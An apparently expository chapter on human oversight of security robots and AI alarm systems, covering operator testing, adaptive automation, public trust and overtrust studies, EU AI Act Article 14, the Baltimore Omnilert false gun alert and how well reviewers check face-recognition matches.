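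Software can paste a knife into an X-ray image quite convincingly. Adding a burglar to live video from a moving robot is harder, because the burglar has to match the light, the weather and the robot's position. Hired actors avoid that problem and can also test the robot, whereas an image added to the operator's screen tests only the operator.

Suppose a firm stages 40 break-ins over several months and records each time whether the robot raised an alarm and whether the operator sent a guard. The robot raises an alarm in 30 cases, and the operator responds to 27 of them (90%). The robot stays silent in the other 10, and she spots 2 of those intruders on video. Together they catch 29 out of 40, or 72.5%, but that total doesn't show that 8 of the 11 misses occurred when the robot was silent. The firm should then find out whether the robot had a clear view of those 8 intruders or was on another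 floor.

Even forty tests give only a rough estimate of how reliably an operator responds to alarms. If she responds to 27 of 30 alarms, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. If the firm split the forty tests among ten operators, it would learn almost nothing about any one of them.

The firm also needs actors who do harmless things, such as fetching a bag from their own car, because an operator who sends a guard to everybody would pass every test with an intruder in it. Someone in charge must be able to stop the response before guards or police use force on an actor.

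### How tests change what operators expect

Staged threats distort the base rate. In the stadium example, the robot raises about 2,009 alarms over a season, 9 of them for real threats. If the security team sends 100 actors with fake weapons through the gate and the robot flags 90, the operator sees 99 threats in about 2,099 alarms. One alarm in 21 now seems to her worth acting on, rather than one in 223.

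This distortion could be useful. Suppose it raises the share of real threats she confirms from 60% to 90%, and the share of false alarms she confirms from 5% to 10%. She would find about 3 more real threats and send guards to about 100 more innocent people, or about 37 for each extra threat. Most firms would accept that if the threats are bombs, but if the tests are for smoking, she is learning to bother innocent people over a minor offence.

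Her measured hit rate applies only while the tests continue. If a firm measured 90% and then stopped testing to save money, her actual hit rate would probably fall below the figure the firm was relying on. The measured rate would also be too high if she could recognise the tests, for example because the same actor always came on a Tuesday.

About nine in ten of the threats the operator sees are staged, so she may treat a real one as another exercise. The team can reduce that risk by requiring her to respond to every threat in the same way until a supervisor tells her it was a test.

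The choice of tests also affects how much the operator trusts the robot. If every actor carries something the robot detects easily, she will be too confident that visitors are safe when it raises no alarm. If the team picks actors to fool it, she will trust it too little. She needs a separate record of how the robot has done with real visitors, as far as that is known.

### Help that arrives when the operator is busy

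Adaptive aiding gives the operator more automation when she is overloaded and less when she is not, which should relieve her on busy evenings without leaving her idle on quiet ones.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested adaptive aid in their reconnaissance simulation with another 16 young adults, who each completed twelve five-minute missions. The aid identified the drone's targets. It stayed off in some missions and always switched on halfway through others. In the adaptive missions, it switched on at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. Both forms of aid improved participants' awareness of changes and reduced their workload, and the researchers report that the adaptive form had larger effects on both.

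The advantage of the adaptive aid is hard to explain. Almost everyone noticed fewer than half of the changes, so the aid stayed off in only four adaptive missions, all with a light workload. In the other adaptive missions, participants received the same aid at the same moment as in the missions where it always switched on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that choosing when to give the aid made a difference, although it is good evidence that the aid helped busy people.

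Ewart de Visser and Parasuraman published two further experiments in 2011, which ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding* page summarises. In one, people working with a target-recognition aid of low, medium or high reliability did better overall than either the people or the aid alone. In the other, people had a lower workload and more trust and self-confidence with an aid that adapted to the task load than with one that was always on or with no aid. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance.

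If software closes alarms to reduce a security operator's workload whenever the queue grows, it does so when she has the least time to notice its mistakes. An intruder who set off several alarms on one side of a site could cause the system to relax its checks on the other side. A safer design would let the software reorder the queue when it grows, but not close any alarms.

Who switches the aid on also matters. Vogl and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators do several computer tasks at once while software estimated their workload. Sometimes the software took over a task by itself, and sometimes the aviator decided whether to hand it over. When aviators made the decision, they relied on the automation more appropriately, spent less time watching a task it was already doing, and kept a better understanding of the situation when control passed between them and the software.

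Some sessions included a display of what the automation was doing and why. Unlike the explanations of vehicle plans described earlier, this display increased workload, and the aviators understood the situation better without it. The researchers recommend showing such information only on request or in certain phases of a flight. A robot's operator could likewise call up the reasons for an alarm when it puzzles her, instead of having them on screen all night.

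## How people at the gate and on the street respond to security robots

Some alarms an operator receives are about how a person responded to the robot, such as a visitor who kept walking after an order to stop or turned round as soon as he saw it. To judge these alarms, the operator needs to know how harmless people usually behave around security robots. She also needs to know how her colleagues behave, because a guard at a gate may let someone through simply because the robot did.

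Researchers have studied what the public thinks of security robots far more than what people do when they meet one.

### A badge check that ends with a strobe light

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has run several online studies about a robot that guards a checkpoint. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, describe a two-minute video that they showed to 200 American adults recruited online:

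1. Two men approach the robot separately and present their badges. The robot checks each badge and directs its owner to the door.
2. The robot refuses entry to a third man and tells him to go to the main security facility.
3. The man looks confused and walks towards the robot, which gives him a final warning.
4. He comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot signals that it may use force and shines an intense strobe light at him. He covers his eyes and retreats.

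The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the robot or the man was at fault. An operator could face the same uncertainty. An accurate report that an unauthorised person ignored a final warning could describe either an intruder or an employee with a worn badge.

Suppose employees pass a gate 20,000 times in a month and the robot fails to read their badges 1% of the time, or 200 times. Each time, it warns the employee to leave, and it reports anyone who tries again instead. If employees try again in one in ten of these cases, the robot will report 20 of them. If two intruders also ignore the warning, only 2 of the 22 reports (9%) will be about intruders. If the reader failed only 0.1% of the time, half of the reports would be about intruders. The operator may therefore gain more from a better badge reader than from better judgement of people's intentions. The robot at San Antonio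 airport did have trouble scanning badges.

The laboratory's studies measure onlookers' attitudes, not operators' reliance. The participants did not supervise the robot, and their answers had no consequences for anyone. One questionnaire is meant to measure what the researchers call "reliance intentions", but participants say how willing they would be to depend on the robot, so it measures trust.

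Women trusted the robot slightly more than men did. Judging by the published test result, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women also rated the robot as more able (4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and more benevolent (3.1 compared with 2.6). Gallimore and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the robot's male voice. All three visitors were men, so male viewers may also have found it easier to imagine themselves in the third visitor's place. The difference is too small for an employer to learn anything useful about an individual guard from it.

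In a later study, *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots*, Lyons, Vo and colleagues (2021) showed each of 320 people one of eight versions of the encounter, which differed in how reliable the robot was and what it said about its intentions towards people. The robot's reliability affected people's trust in it and its perceived trustworthiness, meaning their beliefs about its ability, benevolence and integrity. Its stated intentions also affected perceived trustworthiness.

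Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, recruited 340 people and varied both the robot's stated aims and its authority to make its own decisions. People trusted the robot more when it was described as having benevolent aims rather than self-protective ones. The stated aim seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to pursue it, which makes sense because an aim can only guide a robot that has choices to make. But a manufacturer can write a benevolent description for any robot, so the description gives guards no good reason to trust the robot's judgement of a badge.

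Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed the video to 316 people and found that trust was also related to viewers' agreeableness and to two beliefs about automation: that automated systems are nearly perfect, and that a system that makes any mistake is useless.

### Where the public would accept a robot

Gallimore and colleagues also asked how much people wanted to use a robot like the one in the video in eleven settings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was above the midpoint in only three:

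| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 |
| Government building | 3.06 |
| Police station | 2.89 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 |
| College campus | 2.57 |
| Hospital | 2.40 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Home | 2.00 |

The other two settings were crowd control at military events, which scored 2.75, and at public events, which scored 2.36. The 2021 and 2024 studies also found that people preferred military to public use. These ratings are for a robot that had just used force on a confused man, so people might be more willing to accept an unarmed patrol robot.

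For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 Americans in 2020 and showed them pictures of a Knightscope K5 security robot edited into an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. The interviewees thought the robot could deter crime and bring help faster, and that it would pose less threat of violence to women than a human guard. They worried about hacking, biased judgements and not knowing who controlled it. Many accepted surveillance in places with a high risk of crime, but not face recognition that could identify people who had done nothing wrong.

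None of the interviewees was Black and none was over 64, which is a serious gap because people in the study feared that robots would treat some groups worse than others. Hardly any had encountered a security robot, so they were mostly describing what they imagined.

One interviewee said he would try to avoid a security robot unless someone was harassing him. Harmless people may often avoid these robots, so an operator shouldn't infer much from a man crossing the road when he sees one.

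People also seem to prefer robots that make fewer decisions for themselves. Ye, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy Acceptance Model (AAM)*, showed 236 online participants a video of a security robot that had low, moderate or high autonomy and posed a low or high physical risk to humans. Greater autonomy tended to reduce acceptance, although the effect depended on the risk. People were more willing to accept a robot if they trusted it and thought it useful and easy to use.

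Studies of other kinds of robot have had similar results. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto study in which 32 people were more likely to trust Pepper, a human-shaped robot, when it assisted a human in charge than when it was the authority itself. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, a survey, found that barring people from a building was one of the functions that respondents found most threatening, though the typical rating of the threat to fairness, safety and accountability was only medium.

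A security firm could respond by telling people that a person supervises the robot and can speak through it. This would also address the interviewees' uncertainty about who was in control. But if the operator merely approves whatever the robot decides, people would trust the human check more than they should.

The evidence on appearance is mixed. *Human Security Robot Interaction and Anthropomorphism* (Ye and Robert, 2023) compared three security robots in virtual reality. People rated Pepper as more able and honest than the cone-shaped K5, and were more willing to use it. However, Marcu and colleagues describe another study in which people thought machine-like robots were better suited to jobs such as security guard or customs inspector. Neither preference is a good guide to which robot would detect more threats.

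Among the newest studies, *Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines whether people accept a security robot more readily if it can offer rewards, and *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) examines how fair treatment and fair outcomes affect trust in robots with public authority. Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought polite guard robots were friendlier, fairer and less intimidating than impolite ones, but a polite robot can still stop the wrong people. If politeness makes those people less likely to complain, the operator loses one of the few signs that the robot is misjudging them.

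### Obeying a robot's orders

Willingness to accept a robot is different from willingness to obey it. In one study that Marcu and colleagues summarise, only half of the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, the robot's apparent aggressiveness had little effect on whether people obeyed, but those who disobeyed thought it less safe. In a third, people cheated slightly more and felt less guilty about it when the authority was a robot rather than a human.

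If half of all harmless people ignore a robot's instructions, disobedience is weak evidence of a threat. Even if every attacker ignored the instructions, an attacker would be only twice as likely to do so as a harmless person. At the stadium gate in the earlier example, where 1 visitor in 10,000 is a threat, ignoring the robot would raise that chance to about 1 in 5,000. Disobeying a human guard might be stronger evidence if harmless people usually obeyed the guard. An operator who is unsure about someone could therefore repeat the instruction in her own voice before treating a refusal as suspicious.

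### A robot that asks to be let in

People at a door may also have to decide whether to let a robot through. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator drove it, watched through its camera and chose what it said. It asked approaching residents and visitors to let it in or out. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery.

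Signs at every door told residents not to let strangers follow them in. Less than a week before the study began, students had also received an email warning about thieves who did this.

| Robot | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Food delivery, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

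The delivery disguise had a large effect on people who were alone. Although the samples are small, the plausible range for the true rate with the plain robot (about 7% to 43%) doesn't overlap with the range for the delivery robot (55% to 89%). People often said they couldn't tell what the plain robot was for, but almost everyone who met the delivery robot believed it was delivering cookies, so an attacker would need only a plausible box and a company name to use the same disguise.

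The experiment compared entering with leaving to test whether people took security into account. People helped the robot enter 19% of the time and leave 40% of the time. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to do one as the other, because the difference was not statistically significant. But with 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that people ignored the security risk.

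Groups admitted the plain robot far more often than individuals did. This may be partly because a group needs only one willing person to hold the door. Groups in the study averaged 2.4 people. If each member had independently been as willing as the people who came alone, about 40% of groups would have let the robot in. In fact, 71% did, so something else probably contributed. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have felt reassured by one another's presence and kept their doubts to themselves.

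In the paper's most striking result, people who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb helped it more often than people who didn't. Of those who mentioned a bomb, 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups helped. Of those who didn't, 16 of 39 individuals and 13 of 18 groups helped. These totals combine all three versions, so they include people who let the robot out of the building.

The evidence does not establish that fear of a bomb made people more helpful. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have contributed to it. Some people mentioned a bomb only when the researchers asked afterwards about their worries. According to the paper, the researchers asked helpers what concerns they had had, but asked the others why they had refused. The first question is more likely to bring out a passing thought about a bomb. People in 18 of the 72 trials declined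 the interview, so they had less chance to mention one.

Still, 13 individuals or groups helped a robot that they said might be a bomb. Booth and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had staff and a guard. Some may also have thought a bomb possible but very unlikely, which would make their help less surprising. For an operator, this means that a passer-by who lets a robot through a secure door has not necessarily decided that it is safe.

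Participants' trust in autonomous systems was moderately correlated with whether they helped the robot (r = 0.38). But they rated their trust after the encounter, so helping may have raised it. People who thought a person was controlling the robot were more likely to speak to it than those who thought it was acting on its own (61% compared with 33%), but they were not significantly more likely to help it.

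The study provides almost no evidence about trained guards. One student saw the robot, shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard let both of them in, but he knew about the experiment. Booth and colleagues cite better evidence about employees, a US government audit in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The audit dates from about 1999, when airport security was less strict, and the intruders were human. Still, it suggests that people who work at a secure site can be at least as easy to follow through a door as students.

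One group at a dormitory asked a robot whether it had an access card. Instead of answering, the robot repeated its request to enter, and the group let it in. Staff at a secure site therefore need a way to check a robot's authority to enter, as they would check a visitor's.

### Following a robot in a fire

In an emergency, people have less time to check whether a robot deserves their trust. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had participants work with a robot on an ordinary task so that they could see how it behaved. The researchers then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and the participants chose whether to follow the robot's instructions.

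According to Booth and colleagues' summary, all 26 participants followed the emergency guide robot, including people it had earlier led along obviously indirect routes. Several knew of a simpler way out. When the researchers asked why they had followed it, some pointed to the robot's illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

With 26 out of 26, the true rate for people like these in the same situation is probably at least 89%. It's harder to say how unreasonable they were. A robot that wanders on an ordinary tour gives people a reason to doubt its navigation, but in a real fire it might be connected to the alarm system and receive information about which exit is blocked. Someone who knows only the way she came in can't be sure that it is still safe. The sign may also have persuaded people that the robot was now doing the job it was built for.

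Participants may also have suspected that the alarm was part of the experiment and followed the robot to cooperate with the researchers, who had already asked them to follow it once.

### An active shooter in virtual reality

A simulated attack is closer to counter-terrorism than a simulated fire is, but researchers can't easily stage a convincing one without frightening or injuring people. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Participants wear a headset and move by sliding their feet.

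The participant first meets a real robot in the laboratory, then sees virtual copies of the robot and the room. The robot leads her on a tour of a university building and tells her that she is free to go anywhere and use any exit. This is meant to keep her from assuming that she is supposed to follow the robot, as people in the fire experiment may have done.

In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then gunshots and screams begin, someone dies in view of the participant, and a window shatters beside her. In one of three groups, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off. In the other two, the robot, which is humanlike in one group and more machine-like in the other, asks her to follow it. It has her hide when she could escape through nearby exits, then tries to lead her towards a distant exit near the gunman, although she has seen others flee safely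 through closer ones.

Holbrook and colleagues measure overtrust by how far people follow these recommendations. Their results must be compared with the group whose robot switches off, because frightened people may hide or run the wrong way without any advice. If 30% of that group headed for the distant exit and 50% did so with a working robot, the robot would account for only 20 percentage points.

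The paper describes the method but gives no figures for how many people followed. The researchers report that participants took the simulated attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier experiments with real robots. They were also adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a virtual injury would hurt.

Because the robot's advice during the attack is always bad, the design can reveal over-reliance but not under-reliance. The same simulation could test both if the robot sometimes led people away from a danger they couldn't see.

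### What this suggests about trained staff

The people in the fire experiment were inside the building, apparently in danger, and had to act at once. A remote operator is safe and may have several cameras and a radio link to people at the scene. She also decides for others, so she may feel more responsible for a mistake. We therefore can't use the finding that all 26 people followed the robot to predict how often an operator would accept its judgement of an intruder or an escape route.

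The comparison is closer for a guard at the scene, who could be as frightened as anyone else. He probably knows the exits better than a visitor and may have practised using them, which should make him less dependent on a robot. But he could also be more obedient if his employer has trained him to follow the robot in an emergency. He would then be following procedure, and any fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure without testing the robot.

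Earlier evidence is mixed. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft less often than members of the public did, but complacency affects experts as well as beginners. A trial with guards would be far more informative than further analogies.

The public's obedience also affects how much damage an operator's mistake can do. Suppose 200 people have to leave an airport terminal during an attack, and each would have a 10% chance of choosing a dangerous exit if left alone. On average, 20 would go the wrong way. If they all follow a robot that picks a dangerous exit in 5% of attacks, the average falls to 10, but in one attack out of 20, all 200 go the wrong way.

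If the operator spots half of the robot's wrong routes in time to change them, the average falls to 5. If she approves every route, the average stays at 10, and the crowd may follow more confidently because it believes a person has checked the route. A site that plans to evacuate people with robots should therefore measure both whether the public will follow and how often its operators catch a wrong route in the few seconds available.

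## What the human check must do in law, and how it has worked

When a machine's judgement could lead to a search or an arrest, lawmakers and courts often require a person to check it first. The most detailed such rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the provision, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

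- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

If a border robot reports that someone is hiding in a lorry, the operator must be able to dismiss the report. The supplier must make sure she can find out, for example, that the heat sensor is unreliable near a warm engine. The article requires that she be able to check the robot's reports, but it doesn't require her to check each one.

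The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. A warning alone did little to help people in the spacecraft simulation, so a paragraph on automation bias in the manual would probably not change how operators behave.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, according to recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The two checkers may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. A robot's operator and a guard at the scene could therefore meet the requirement, although the guard's check would add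 less if the guard had already heard the operator call the match "confirmed".

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities don't need the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Much counter-terrorism work could fall under this exception, so a private firm inside a stadium could face a stricter rule than the police outside it.

A separate part of the Act limits when police may use live face recognition in public. The permitted purposes include preventing a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack and finding people suspected of certain serious crimes.

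### Which security systems are covered

Whether Article 14 applies depends on what the system judges and what it is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses treats common security tasks very differently:

| Task | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Comparing passers-by with a watchlist | High-risk, with the two-person check |
| Confirming that a visitor is the person she claims to be | Not high-risk as biometric identification |
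| Inferring anger or stress from a face or voice | High-risk |
| Detecting or identifying people for border control | High-risk |
| Detecting a gun, a smoker or an open door | Not clearly on the list |
| Any task solely for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |

The fifth row covers much of what patrol robots do. A robot that reports a man with a gun could cause a more dangerous response than one that recognises a shoplifter, but only the robot that recognises the shoplifter clearly falls under Article 14.

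The national security exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who owns it. A robot that an intelligence agency uses only to guard a secret site is outside the Act, but the Act applies if the police borrow the robot for ordinary patrols.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. So there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

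### How police came for a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, a human check in Baltimore County, Maryland, reached the right answer but failed to stop an armed response. A camera system had mistaken a 16-year-old's bag of crisps for a gun as he waited with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The alert passed from software to reviewers to police, much as an alert from a patrol robot would.

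The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, examines video from a school's existing cameras. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the company's own staff review alerts that meet a set threshold and forward them to the school, where officials decide whether to involve the police. The events that evening were as follows:

1. The software flagged the object with 90% confidence, and Omnilert's monitoring team approved the alert, according to the students' legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises.
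2. At 7.04pm the alert went out for review. It reached 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police.
3. By 7.06pm the school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police official had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
4. The school's principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone. She did not notice the message cancelling it.
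5. At 7.17pm she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, he called the local precinct.
6. At 7.23pm the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The number of recipients and the account of the missed message come from a report by the state's inspector general for education, as described by The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. Officers, some with guns drawn, ordered four students to their knees and handcuffed them, but found no gun.

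The three officials had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Even the two-person rule in Article 14 would have added nothing to their decision. The failure came afterwards, when the principal acted on the cancelled alert and nobody after her checked its status.

Accounts differ on why. A lawyer for the students, who sued in November 2026, told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general says she missed it. A clearer display might have prevented the police response if she missed the cancellation, but if she knew about it and disagreed, the school system needed a rule on who could reopen an alert. No court has ruled on this.

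The principal's doubts also seem not to have reached the officers. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, she wrote that the object might not be a weapon, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

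The 90% figure may have made the alert more convincing than it should have been. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts needed a police response, so if the figure was meant as the chance that the object was a gun, it was probably far too high. It may only have been a score for how closely the object resembled a gun.

The students' lawyer says the system raises 12 false alerts a day in the county. With more than 7,000 cameras, that is only about one per camera every 19 months, but staff still see false alerts every day and very few alerts that matter.

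The order of the messages made matters worse. Fifteen people received the alert before the reviewers had finished, so the cancellation had to reach all of them to work. If only the reviewers had received the first message, and everyone else had heard only about confirmed alerts, the principal would have had nothing to report. But warnings about a real gun would then have taken about two minutes longer, and fewer people could have noticed if the reviewers wrongly cancelled an alert.

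The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and reconsidering how many people receive alerts. School officials said that administrators had attended training before the system went live, but produced no attendance records.

The inspector general also found that the software showed no bias, because it considers objects and movement, not race or gender. But it could still make more mistakes about some groups than others, since lighting, clothing and camera positions can differ between groups. The inspector general's reasoning also doesn't cover the people who responded. The student is Black, and the student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

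In another case, Omnilert's software allegedly missed a real gun, so reviewers had no alert to check. In January 2025 a student shot another student dead in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, a Nashville school that used Omnilert. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, an injured student's lawsuit alleges that the system failed to detect the handgun. The lawsuit quotes a school spokesman as saying that the gunman was not close enough to the camera.

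### How well people check face matches

The Baltimore reviewers had to tell a gun from a bag of crisps. Checking a face match can be harder, because many strangers look alike.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of face photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried each label for about half of the volunteers, so the labels contained no real information. The analysis covered 343 people.

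| What volunteers saw | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers were about equally good at telling faces apart with and without labels. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers declared a match, and the effect was the same whether the label came from a computer or a human. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step on their seven-point scale of certainty, but this applies only to the middle of the scale. On average, ratings differed by 0.39 of a step between the two labels.

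The influence was therefore modest, and giving a label some weight can be reasonable. If the labels had been right 90% of the time, the best way to combine them with the photographs would have been to shift the threshold more than ten times as far. But a reviewer who does this is no longer giving a separate opinion, so a procedure that meets a legal requirement for a second opinion will differ from one a firm would use to get the most accurate joint decision.

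The volunteers also rejected many correct matches, which matters more as the software improves. In 2025, 0.56% of the Metropolitan Police's face-recognition alerts were false, or about six in every 1,000. Reviewers as good as the volunteers would catch four or five of those six, but would also reject about 278 of the 994 true alerts. If two such reviewers worked separately and both had to accept a match, about 6% of false matches and 52% of true ones would get through.

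Police officers should do better than this in practice, because Howard and colleagues chose unusually difficult pairs and their volunteers were members of the public, who worked on paper and could not ask anyone for identification. However, the volunteers could take as long as they liked.

Later work suggests that harder conditions increase the software's influence. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found, as its title indicates, that people also relied more on the software when they were short of time. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Masks and time pressure are both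 likely when a robot flags someone in a crowd.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex gathered some of the best evidence about how officers check alerts when they observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's live face-recognition trials in 2018 and 2019. Officers assessed 42 alerts and rejected 16 as not credible. Of the 26 people they accepted as matches, four disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that 14 were the wrong person.

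Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers accepted at least 14 of 30 false matches, or 47%. That is nearly twice the volunteers' rate, although the faces and conditions were different. Because the software has since improved greatly, far fewer false matches now reach officers, but this doesn't show that officers have become better at rejecting them.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but guidance from the College of Policing leaves the decision to stop someone to an officer. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. One reason was that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept officers' review of each match as a substitute for this, because people also make mistakes about identity.

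In Detroit, a human check failed because it depended on the software's result. Police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a still from a video of a theft. Before the arrest, they showed a line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out but had seen the theft only on the same video. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They now need separate evidence, such as something that places the suspect at the scene.

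### What makes a check effective

A useful check needs independent information. The Detroit contractor looked for a resemblance that the software had already found, and the Baltimore principal enlarged the image that had set off the alert. A robot's operator can often get independent information, for example by asking the person what he is holding.

The checker also needs enough time, although the Baltimore reviewers needed only two minutes. When a delay could be deadly, guards can move closer or clear the area while the operator checks, since these steps are easier to undo than pointing a gun at someone.

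The reviewer needs the authority to cancel a response, and others need to know when they may reopen the alert. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This would be dangerous as an absolute rule, because a teacher who can see a real gun should call the police whatever the reviewers decided. It would be safer to require anyone who reopens an alert to acknowledge the cancellation and state their new evidence, which the principal did not have.

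Finally, the decision has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. A cancellation should replace the original alert, so that anyone who opens an old link sees that it was cancelled. The dispatcher should also check the alert's status before sending officers, and tell them if it changes while they are on the way. A firm can test this by cancelling a staged alert and checking whether the guard turns back.

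### Does the human check mainly shift blame?

Critics argue that organisations keep people in these systems partly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He argued in 2022 that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

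The response in Baltimore partly fits this criticism. Omnilert told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that the AI system had "operated as designed" because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. The school superintendent defended it similarly. If a false alarm followed by a review counts as success, any harm that follows must be the fault of the people. The Baltimore Banner reported that the school system's spokesperson at first said the principal had followed protocol. The school system later announced reminders and retraining on the protocol.

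The reviewers absorbed blame, but they also kept false alerts from reaching the police. If the lawyer's figure is right and every alert had gone straight to the police, officers would have made about 12 needless trips a day to the county's schools.

The blame also does not have to fall on the last person involved. The students are suing the company, the county, the school board and individual officials, including the safety director who had correctly cancelled the alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, reports in *Omnilert* that they want the court to bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Those are mostly decisions for managers. The principal could have waited until she reached the safety office, but it was not her decision to send alerts and cancellations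 as separate text messages.

The criticism is strongest where an operator approves every alarm, because her employer then gains only someone to hold responsible for the decision. Green proposes that public agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it. Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.
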